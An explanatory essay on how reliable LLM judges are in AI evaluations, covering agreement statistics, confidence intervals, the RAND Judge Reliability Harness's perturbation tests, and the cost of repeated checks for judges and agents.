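# The cost and reproducibility of reliability testing for AI evaluations

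## What is an evaluation pipeline, and when is it reliable?

An AI evaluation measures how an AI model behaves, such as how often it solves mathematics problems, refuses dangerous requests or writes a competent essay. Developers use the results to compare models and to help decide whether to release one. When every question has a single right answer, a short program can mark the replies. Essays and long conversations have to be read, and human readers are slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use a second language model, known as the judge or autograder, to mark them. The published score then depends on both models, and a fault in the judge can look just like a strength or weakness in the model it grades.

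### One essay's route to a score

Suppose a schoolbook publisher wants to know how well a model writes argumentative essays. The publisher prepares 100 essay questions, which are the items of the evaluation. One asks whether schools should start later in the morning. The model under test replies with a 400-word essay. Software then combines the question, the essay and a rubric, which lists the criteria for each grade from 1 to 6, into a prompt for the judge. The judge returns a short justification and a grade, say 4, and the software extracts and stores the grade. After 100 essays, the software averages the grades, and the publisher reports 3.4 out of 6.

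An evaluation pipeline is the whole chain from the items to the reported average, and the harness is the software that runs it. Any part of the pipeline can change the final number. For instance, if the rubric doesn't mention length, the judge may or may not reward long essays. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) treat the judge model, the rubric and the prompt template as one system, and note that evaluators rarely measure its reliability or report it beside their results. In their early trials on one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote reasoning that did not match the score it returned, so they used a different model for that benchmark.

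Many pipelines compare responses in pairs instead of grading them. The judge picks the better of two responses to the same question, and the software turns these picks into a win rate or a ranking.

### Consistent and wrong

Reliability means that the same thing gets the same score every time. If the publisher submits the school-hours essay five times and gets 4 every time, the judge is reliable on that essay. Validity means that the score measures what the publisher says it measures. A judge that gives a 4 to anything with five paragraphs and a formal tone would also return 4 all five times, but the score would have little to do with the quality of the argument. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading whatever the temperature.

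Real judges come close to this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, had the highest agreement with itself across repeats, 0.992 out of 1, but also the worst position bias. An unbiased judge that sees each pair in both orders should choose the response in the first position half the time, and Qwen's share was 19 percentage points away from half. The bias helps to explain the consistency, since a judge that favors one position will tend to favor it on every repeat.

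*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found the same gap between consistency and agreement with human raters, using scores from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B graded 300 short responses three times each and gave identical scores on 97.3% of them. Its scores averaged 23 points above those of nine human raters and correlated with them at only 0.275, while the humans correlated with one another at 0.967. These judges are small and old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. Repeated grading cannot detect a steady error in any judge.

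A better judge does not always help, because the judge may be asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count false assertions by cooperating AI agents. The judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, so it counted an agent as hallucinating even when the agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the wrong count when the researchers used the original scoring method. The error also affected some of the compared conditions more than others, so it biased the result instead of averaging out like noise.

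Repeating an evaluation tests only one aspect of a judge's reliability. Researchers also need to compare the judge's verdicts with a trusted reference and check that its scores change when they deliberately edit an essay to make it better or worse. These edits are called perturbations.

### Measuring agreement with a human

The simplest comparison is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference verdict, usually a human's. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the publisher counts grades of 5 and 6 as a pass, and a teacher passes 10 of the 100 essays. The table compares a judge that fails every essay with a more selective one.

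| | Judge that fails everything | Selective judge |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 10 essays the teacher passed | passes 0 | passes 8 |
| Of the 90 essays the teacher failed | fails 90 | fails 78 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 74% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

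Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their usual proportion of passes and fails but assigned them at random. The selective judge passes 20% of essays and the teacher 10%, so by chance both would pass the same essay 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1) and both would fail it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 74%. Observed agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or 0.46. For the judge that fails everything, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

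Kappa depends on the proportion of good and bad essays, so it can change even when the judge does not. If the selective judge graded 50 good and 50 bad essays and identified the same fraction of each correctly as before, its kappa would rise from 0.46 to 0.67. For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer the average of the two fractions. The selective judge correctly identifies 80% of good essays and 87% of bad ones, which gives 83% on either set. The judge that fails everything gets 50%, the same as random guessing. When nearly all items fall into one category, kappa can be very low even if graders agree well, which is why *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out of its results. Publishing the four counts behind a table like the one above takes little effort and lets readers compute whichever measure they trust.

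Chance does not always explain the whole gap between published agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with expert human labels, Norman and colleagues report agreement of 79–85% but kappas of only 0.38–0.51, and they attribute the difference to chance. With three roughly equally common verdicts (first, second, tie), however, 83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. Their percentages leave out the items that humans called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. On RewardBench, which has only two verdicts, chance does account for the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement implies a kappa near 0.91, and the study reports 0.90.

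When only the order matters, rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering matches the human's, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. One version, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs ordered alike minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Rank correlation ignores harshness, so a judge that grades every essay exactly one point below the teacher has a perfect rank correlation and 0% agreement. Ordinary correlation can also miss harshness. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a slightly harsh judge that has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45, while pairs of human experts on the paper's data reach a kappa of 0.80.

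A judge can often disagree with people on single items and still rank AI systems much as they do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 comparisons between nine AI systems, each already decided by public vote, and had five judges decide them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same verdict every time on the comparisons it repeated. Its kappa with the human votes was only 0.30, but its ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, with just 2 of the 36 pairs of systems reversed. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 15 pairs reversed. Scattered errors on single items tend to cancel in an average, but a systematic bias remains.

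Only one user voted on each comparison in that study, so some of the disagreement comes from the voters. Human reference judgments are often less reliable than they look. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 400 descriptions of software changes. Six people had graded how well each description captured the change, and all six gave the same grade to only 8.5% of them. A judge's agreement with the median of such grades means little unless we know how well a single human agrees with the rest of the panel.

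### What 7 out of 10 can establish

The publisher's 100 questions are a sample of all the questions it might have asked, and another 100 would give a somewhat different average. The standard error estimates how much the average typically varies from sample to sample. For a proportion p measured on N items, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result.

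Suppose the judge's pass or fail verdict matches the teacher's on 7 of 10 essays. The standard error is 0.145, and the textbook 95% interval runs from 42% to 98%. If the judge matched all 10, the standard error would be zero and the interval would shrink to exactly 100%, wrongly implying no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method is unreliable on small samples. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals in its simulations contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

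They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which collects all the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With z = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

If the judge agrees with the teacher on 7 out of 10 essays, the interval for its agreement rate is about 40% to 89%. The judge might disagree with the teacher more often than not, or it might agree nearly as often as a colleague would. With 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to 60–78%. Precision grows with the square root of the number of essays, so halving the interval takes roughly four times as many. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a statistics package that reports nothing on fewer than 15 items. The paper also cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which report any statistics.

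A confidence interval around the publisher's 3.4 accounts for the random selection of essay questions but not for the judge's bias. Adding a thousand more essays would only narrow the interval around a biased score. High agreement between the judge and human graders does not protect against this. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of declaring a difference that does not exist is highest when judge and human agree almost perfectly. He recommends having people grade a small subset, estimating the judge's bias from it, and correcting the full result.

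### Three senses of "reproducible"

A rival publisher who doubts the 3.4 can check it in several ways, all of which people call reproducing the result. The terminology is inconsistent. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a review of 34 definitions of reproducibility and related terms. In 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, ACM, 2020). For pipelines with a judge, it is easier to describe what the checker does than to rely on these terms.

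The cheapest check is to recompute the result from stored data. The rival averages the 100 saved grades again, without calling any model. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) allows this on a large scale by releasing 170,890 judge calls and scripts that regenerate the numbers in the paper. Recomputing catches arithmetic and analysis errors, but it doesn't test whether the judge would give the same grades again.

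To measure how steady a pipeline is, another team has to rerun the same software with the same items, judge and settings, and collect fresh output. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, which is loose enough to cover both this and recomputing scores from saved output. A rerun won't expose a consistent bias, because a judge that rewards five-paragraph answers will reward them again.

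The most demanding check is to look for the same finding with a new setup, such as other essay questions, another judge or a rewritten rubric. ACM now reserves "replicated" for work by a different team with a different setup. Han and Kim changed only the judge, and the ranking of systems often changed too. Desai and colleagues argue that when checks conflict, those that vary more of the experiment should generally take precedence. That seems right for claims such as "this model writes better essays than that one", which are supposed to hold regardless of who grades the essays.

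### The price of another check

Providers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They usually charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. In April 2026, the list prices that Norman and colleagues collected ranged from $0.15 per million input tokens for GPT-4o-mini to $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. They left out output prices because their judges wrote only short verdicts. Input prices alone understate the cost of a judge that reasons at length before it grades.

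A single judgment is cheap. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), two sets of 612 judge calls used about 790 and 925 tokens per call. At 1,000 input tokens per essay, judging the publisher's 100 essays takes 100,000 input tokens, which cost 50 cents at the highest price, $5 per million tokens, and 1.5 cents at the lowest, $0.15 per million.

However, combining these checks multiplies the number of calls. Five repeats, three judges, and four edited versions of each essay beside the original turn 100 calls into 7,500, not counting the cost of paying a teacher for reference grades. Each call helps the publisher estimate the error in its 3.4 but also adds to the cost. Dev and colleagues cut three of their four benchmarks to ten samples each because altering every sample would have cost too much, and running eight tests on ten samples still took 80 calls. A judge that gets 7 of 10 such samples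 right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

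## How does software test whether a judge is reliable?

The publisher could test its judge by hand by rewriting some essays, recording the grade each new version deserves, and comparing the judge's grades with those. Software can do most of this work. In February 2026, Dev and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, released the open-source Judge Reliability Harness, which uses language models to write the altered essays. They tried it on four judges and found none that was reliable everywhere. The credibility of their results depends on what each test compares, which the project's documentation explains more clearly than the paper does.

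### Four stages

The harness first loads a dataset and renames its columns so that every row holds a request, a response and an expected score. For the publisher, these would be the question, the essay and a teacher's grade. One language model then writes altered versions of the responses, and another checks them. The judge grades the altered versions, and the harness counts how often the judge's scores match the expected ones.

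The source of the expected score changes what a test measures. RAND's *User Guide* uses scores from human graders in its examples for essays and harmful requests. Suppose the teacher gave the school-hours essay a 5, and the judge gives it a 4 both before and after someone adds blank lines. The judge fails the formatting test because its score differs from the teacher's, even though the blank lines didn't change it. For datasets without human scores, the guide offers the option of using the judge's own grades for the unedited responses as the expected scores. The same judge would then pass, because it gave the essay a 4 both times.

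### What the harness does to a response

RAND's *Reliability Tests* defines the tests for single responses, and the table lists the main ones.

| Test | Change to the response | What a reliable judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | New text contradicts the original, on the same topic and in the same tone | Change its verdict |
| Format invariance (three tests) | Extra blank lines, extra spaces within lines, or indented lines | Keep its score |
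| Paraphrase | New wording, same meaning | Keep its score |
| Longer version | More explanation, same facts | Keep its score |
| Shorter version | Fewer words, same key facts | Keep its score |
| Stochastic stability | None: the response is an exact copy | Give every copy the same score |
| Synthetic ordinal | A new response, written to deserve a chosen grade | Give that grade |

Label flips work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response helps with a crime, but not for essays, because an essay arguing that schools should start earlier can be as good as one arguing the opposite. Dev and colleagues left the label flip out of their essay tests.

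Harmless edits can't expose a judge that is stuck on one verdict, so Chen and colleagues measure two quantities:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and a judge that changes it after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, the same as a judge that is mediocre on both measures, so Chen and colleagues report S and R separately. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and set the cutoffs so that judges kept at least 90% of their verdicts after harmless edits. With those cutoffs, S averaged 0.945 but R averaged only 0.319. The judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that human readers had confirmed as overclaiming.

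More obvious edits can also fail to change a verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model wrote one response to satisfy each rubric and another to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The judge's verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

The synthetic ordinal test takes more steps. To get an essay that deserves a 2, the harness shows a language model examples of essays graded 2 and asks for a new one. A validating model then grades the new essay. If the grade isn't a 2, the harness raises the temperature, which makes the model's output more varied, and tries again. It can also drop essays that are too similar to the originals.

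### Breaking a rule inside a transcript

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, so its judge has to read a whole transcript. A single bad message may be enough to break the rubric. RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide* describes how four language-model roles produce such a transcript from a real one:

- The planner reads the rubric and the agent's messages, then lists the messages to change and how. If the rubric forbids a certain tool, the plan might have the agent use it halfway through.
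- The editor rewrites the listed messages one at a time.
- The summarizer keeps a running summary of the conversation, so that later edits fit with earlier ones.
- The verifier, which is optional, checks that the finished transcript really does break the rule.

A companion test uses the same roles to produce transcripts that should pass. It exposes judges that report violations where there are none.

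Before the judge sees any of this, the harness opens a review page in the browser, where a reviewer accepts, edits or rejects each item. If the user turns the review off, the harness accepts everything. In Dev and colleagues' experiment, reviewers accepted all the altered essays and single responses unchanged. They changed at least one message in 14 of the 16 agent transcripts meant to break a rule, but in only 2 of the 16 meant to pass. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the model that edited the transcripts. Part of the gap may also arise because the software returns a transcript unedited when the verifier finds that it already passes, which leaves the reviewer little to correct.

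### Four judges, four benchmarks

The experiment used one set of graded essays and three benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts. PERSUADE contains argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, with human scores from 1 to 6. FORTRESS covers requests that threaten national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content more broadly, and AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks with many steps. The experiment took ten samples from each of the first three and sixteen from AgentHarm.

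GPT-4o mini wrote the altered responses and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked them instead, so it sometimes approved its own responses. The table gives each judge's average accuracy across the tests on each benchmark.

| Judge | PERSUADE (grades 1–6) | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | 81.3% |
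| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 90.6% |

Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, came first or joint first on three benchmarks and was half a point behind on the essays. Dev and colleagues describe the judges as robust on FORTRESS and HarmBench and fragile on PERSUADE, which is true of raw accuracy. But random guessing among six grades would be right 17% of the time, against 50% on a yes-or-no question. With a correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa, the judges average about 0.37 on the essays and 0.30 on HarmBench, so they may not have been worse at judging essays even though they were wrong more often.

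The label-flip results also cast doubt on the word "robust". On FORTRESS, the judges gave the intended verdict on only 50% of flipped responses, their lowest average on that benchmark. GPT-4o mini may have softened some of the harmful text it was supposed to write, as GPT-4o apparently did with the agent transcripts. A judge that correctly called the softened text harmless would then be marked wrong. The reviewers did accept these responses, though.

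The Wilson intervals are wide, running from 17% to 69% for a judge that matches the expected grade on 4 of 10 essays and from 6% to 51% for one that matches on 2 of 10. Running eight tests on the same ten essays adds less information than 80 different essays would. The harness can estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the score on random samples of the results. However, the guide's example settings draw ten samples, each a tenth of the dataset, so with ten essays each sample contains only one essay.

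Dev and colleagues also compare how much each judge's scores vary from test to test. Claude's scores varied most on the essays and least on HarmBench, while Gemini's did the reverse. Dev and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the task. The standard deviations were between 11 and 17 points, but a single score from ten essays has a standard error of about 15 points, so chance alone could produce this pattern.

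On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 transcripts with violations, while the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 transcripts that should have passed, while the others flagged 1 each. Each gap is only three transcripts, so this is weak evidence that Opus is too lenient or Gemini too strict. Even if Opus and GPT-4o disagreed on only three violations and GPT-4o was right about all of them, two equally good judges would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The intervals for their detection rates also overlap, at 44–86% for Opus and 64–97% for GPT-4o.

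### Did formatting cause the failures?

The paper concludes that changes in formatting lower judges' scores more than changes in wording do. On HarmBench and the essays, the lowest average came from a formatting test, but on FORTRESS the judges scored lower on paraphrases (58%) than on the formatting tests (73–83%).

Dev and colleagues describe the stochastic stability test as a comparison between exact copies of the same response. According to the RAND guide, however, the harness compares every score with the expected one. The essay results fit the guide's description, since the paper reports the test's average error in grades. The test therefore measures how often the judge agrees with the human grader on unedited essays, which makes it a useful baseline.

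| Essay test | Judge gives the expected grade | Average error, in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Extra blank lines | 35.0% | 1.30 |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5% | 0.50 |
| Indented lines | 40.0% | 0.68 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 0.95 |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 0.83 |
| Synthetic essays | 68.0% | 0.34 |

The judges disagreed with the human grade on most of the unedited essays. Accuracy was higher with two of the three formatting edits than on exact copies, and only 2.5 points lower with the third. The ranges in the paper imply that, on exact copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 20% of the human grades, GPT-4o and Llama each matched 30%, and Gemini matched 70%, but that all four matched 40% when lines were indented. Indentation is unlikely to have made three of the judges better at grading essays.

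Claude's failures on the exact copies seem to come from grading consistently too harshly or too generously, which is unrelated to formatting. Its grades had a correlation of 0.94 with the human grades but differed from them by 0.9 of a grade on average.

Blank lines are the exception, because the average error rose from 0.83 to 1.30 grades and three of the four judges got worse, although accuracy barely changed. The blank lines themselves may have caused this, or GPT-4o mini may have introduced other changes when adding them. The harness uses a language model for even the formatting edits, so the model retypes the whole essay and could drop a paragraph.

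The HarmBench results are more puzzling. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini scored 71–85% on exact copies but only 40–47% on copies with extra spaces within the lines, while Llama rose from 38% to 93%. The four-judge average fell from 68% to 55%, which doesn't show Llama's rise. Either the spaces affected the judges in opposite ways, or the two tests didn't use the same responses. The second explanation is plausible because most HarmBench scores are multiples of 1/15, which ten responses cannot produce.

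The text and tables disagree elsewhere too. The text gives 40% as Gemini's score on paraphrased essays and as the lowest score on any paraphrase test. In the tables, no judge scored below 50% on paraphrased essays, and the 40% is from FORTRESS. The text also reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 for the essay benchmark, but these come only from the synthetic essays. On paraphrases of real student essays, Claude's correlation was 0.33. Dev and colleagues also suggest that typos are more likely than changes in meaning to disrupt judges, but they didn't test typos.

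A better design would grade each original twice and its edited version once, then calculate

effect of the edit = agreement between original and edited version − agreement between the two gradings of the original

This calculation doesn't use the human grade, so a judge that is always one grade too harsh is not penalized. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) use the same subtraction to measure the effect of rewording the judge's instructions. They gave 25 judges each item under two wordings and repeated both. When rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, one Claude Haiku model gave the same rating 99.8% of the time with identical instructions and 79.2% with reworded ones, a drop of about 21 points. Averaged over the judges they considered steady enough to interpret, the drop was 18 points on these ratings and between 3 and 6 points on three tasks with two possible answers.

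Ratings remained the least stable task even after Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the five levels into two. This is stronger evidence that graded scales may be unreliable, as the RAND paper suggests, than that paper's own ten essays. Subtracting a judge's disagreement with itself can make an erratic judge look insensitive to wording, because it has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline for changes to a judge's design, reporting how much more disagreement each change produces than two identical runs do.

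Chen and colleagues compared verdicts before and after formatting edits to the graded text. Only 2.9% of verdicts changed, fewer than for any other edit they measured. This doesn't show that formatting is harmless in general, because they tested only 20 formatting edits and designed their cutoffs to keep verdict changes rare. But it makes the RAND paper's ranking of formatting as worse than wording look doubtful.

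### When the test itself is wrong

All these scores depend on the edits doing what they were meant to do, and often they don't. Chen and colleagues had three people check 190 model-written edits that were supposed to leave the strength of a claim unchanged, and only 96 passed. All 92 edits that made the text longer failed, because the readers could not agree often enough on whether the additions changed the claim. Some edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't stop this, but a simple program that rejected a list of such phrases cut the share of affected edits from 67% to 11%.

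The same problem could affect the harness's longer versions. The generating model adds explanation to an essay, and the judge is supposed to ignore it. But a fuller explanation often makes an essay better, and a teacher might well raise the grade. In that case, the test is wrong to fault a judge that also raises it. Paraphrases carry some of this risk too. *perturber* (2026), which describes another editing tool, had a language model compare texts before and after editing. The model judged that the meaning stayed the same after every formatting edit but after only 74% of word-level edits.

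Validation by a second model is of limited help. According to RAND's *Developer Guide*, the validating model uses the same grading templates as the judge. This effectively makes it another judge, so validation will miss any blind spot the two share. In the synthetic ordinal test, the harness also keeps trying until the validator gives the intended grade, which selects essays that are easy for language models to grade. The guide's example configuration uses GPT-4o mini as generator, validator and judge. RAND's experiment avoided this, although the generator and validator were closely related to two of the judges.

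A synthetic response can be correctly labelled and still be unrealistic. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 real answers from high-school mathematics exams and had language models write 224 more while posing as students. Human experts graded both sets. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the expert's score on 67.6% of the synthetic answers but only 37.7% of the real ones. The other three judges also did worse on real answers. On a sample of 50 real answers, a second human grader matched the first 82% of the time. The RAND essays show almost the same gap, with 68% on synthetic essays and 37.5% on unedited student work. The mathematics study is stronger evidence because it is much larger and experts graded the synthetic answers too. A publisher that tested its judge only on synthetic essays could easily overestimate the judge's accuracy by a factor of nearly two.

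Mao and colleagues found that the models' mistakes fell into a few predictable types, while students' mistakes were more varied. Other results are mixed. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), two evaluators compared factual errors written by experts with errors written by a model, without knowing which were which, and 82.5% of the evaluations were ties. The same paper cites an earlier project, BUMP, whose creators wrote all their errors by hand because model-written ones were systematically different. Models can probably imitate a factual error, such as a wrong date, more easily than muddled reasoning in a proof.

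Synthetic tests may still be good enough for ranking scoring methods. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had language models damage correct texts to varying degrees and ranked automatic scoring methods by how well their scores tracked the damage. The rank correlation with human-based rankings was above 0.9 in some Czech and Slovak question-answering tests, but for news summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the generating model and its instructions. Most of the scoring methods were older and simpler than a language-model judge. Eigler and colleagues warn against using the same model to generate the tests and judge them. They also suggest that a new task may still require a small set of human grades to check the synthetic ranking.

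Some edits don't need a model to generate them. The software behind *BabelJudge* (2026) uses fixed rules to cut sentences from the end of a response, shuffle sentences, alter numbers, remove names or repeat sentences as padding. Repetition makes a response longer and plainly worse, so a judge that rewards it is clearly wrong. A few lines of code could also add blank lines to the school-hours essay without changing its words. Fixed rules can't paraphrase, though, and padding by repetition is unrealistic because few students lengthen an essay that way.

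## What does reliability testing cost, and what gets cut?

A script can add blank lines to an essay for free, but the publisher still pays for every altered essay that the judge grades. The cost of testing a judge has three parts:

cost = (items × tests × judges × repeats × price per call) + (writing and validating the edits) + (human review)

If the publisher expands its evaluation to 500 essays and runs them through the eight essay tests in the RAND harness, with four judges and three repeats, it will need 500 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 48,000 judge calls. These would cost about $77 at $0.0016 each, or about $7,800 at $0.162 each. A later section explains where these two prices come from and what the extra money buys.

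Differences in token price and token count can together make one judge call cost a hundred times as much as another. Dev and colleagues list Llama 4 Maverick at $0.24 per million input tokens and $0.97 per million output tokens, so a call that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,400 costs $0.0016. They list Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25, which makes the same call cost $0.04. If Opus also reasons at length and writes 6,300 tokens before it grades, the call costs $0.162.

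Extra judges and repeats increase only the grading cost, because the harness generates each edit once and all judges grade the same copy. Every test except stochastic stability needs new text, so 500 essays require 3,500 edits, plus 3,500 validations if a second model checks each edit. The table assumes that every model call has the same price and that a reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends one minute on each edit.

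| Part of the bill | Number | At $0.0016 a call | At $0.162 a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | 48,000 | $77 | $7,776 |
| Writing the edits | 3,500 | $6 | $567 |
| Validating the edits | 3,500 | $6 | $567 |
| Human review | 3,500 | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| Total | | about $1,840 | about $10,660 |

With cheap judges, the reviewer accounts for 95% of the total cost. Dropping the third repeat would save the publisher only $26, and using an even cheaper judge would not noticeably change the total. The third repeat costs about $2,600 with expensive judges, which makes it tempting to cut.

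The formula leaves out the human reference grades, which can cost more than everything else combined. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 305 desktop-computer tasks and had people label every step of one agent's attempt at each task. An annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 hours. A judge model could label the same 305 attempts for $10 to $250, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Even at $5 an hour, the human labels would have cost a hundred times as much as the most expensive judge.

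### Why agents cost more

All of this assumes that the responses already exist. A judge can grade a saved essay repeatedly, but the publisher has to rerun the task to find out whether the model under test behaves the same way twice. For an AI agent, this is usually the expensive part, because an agent works in many steps and the model typically rereads the record of its earlier steps at each one.

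Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks that cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The agents made 21,730 attempts at tasks and used about 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per attempt. That is roughly a hundred times what a judge needs for a short essay. The runs cost about $40,000 at September 2025 prices.

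A single pass through a benchmark cost an average of $13 for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and more than $450 for Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. The cost also depended on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on this benchmark, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

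The $40,000 covered one run of each setup. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of eight runs at about $320,000. Repeats matter for agents because an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. On a customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face cites, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs.

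Single runs also make the leaderboard's findings harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues compared models at higher and lower reasoning effort and found that more reasoning failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. In their abstract, they describe this as reduced accuracy in most runs, although the 21 includes any ties. If reasoning effort made no difference, a count of 21 or more would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time, as often as 36 coin flips give at least 21 heads. The finding is therefore decent evidence against a large, dependable benefit from extra reasoning, but weak evidence that it lowers accuracy.

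Judging can be expensive too. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 416 per paper. The judge grades each criterion separately and rereads the paper, the full rubric and the most relevant of the agent's files each time, which adds up to about 50 million input tokens per paper. At March 2025 prices, grading one attempt cost about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge and about $830 with the larger o1, and the two matched human graders almost equally well.

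The agent's attempt cost about $400 in model calls. A repeated evaluation of one agent therefore costs

tasks × attempts per task × (price of an attempt + price of grading it)

Three attempts at each of the 20 papers cost 20 × 3 × ($400 + $66), or about $28,000. With o1 as the judge, the total would be about $74,000, and grading would cost about twice as much as the attempts themselves. Checking whether the judge is consistent is much cheaper than checking whether the agent is, because grading a saved attempt again costs $66, while running and grading a new attempt costs $466.

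More recent prices are still substantial. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a public leaderboard's June 2026 figures for the cost of one pass through five benchmarks.

| Model under test | SWE-bench Multimodal | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-bench | Commit0 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 | $2,270 | $1,305 | $715 | $735 | $674 | $5,699 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1,453 | $122 | $760 | $460 | $300 | $3,095 |
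| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $641 | $297 | $935 | $810 | $64 | $2,747 |

Eight passes through all five benchmarks with all three models would cost about $92,000. Shi and colleagues try to lower such costs by stopping an attempt once a small classifier can predict how it will end. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, this saved about a third of the input tokens and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. The classifier has to learn from other agents' earlier attempts at the same benchmark, so the method can't help with a new one.

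Some benchmarks require the agent to train its own models, so the bill includes computing time as well as tokens. MLE-bench, for example, consists of 75 data-science competitions, and each pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours. Hugging Face estimates that a pass costs about $5,500 in total. Roughly half of that is the cost of GPU time, which cheaper tokens won't reduce.

### What evaluators leave out

Evaluators often cite cost when they skip repeat runs or shrink a test, and readers can use the evaluators' own figures to check whether the saving was worth it.

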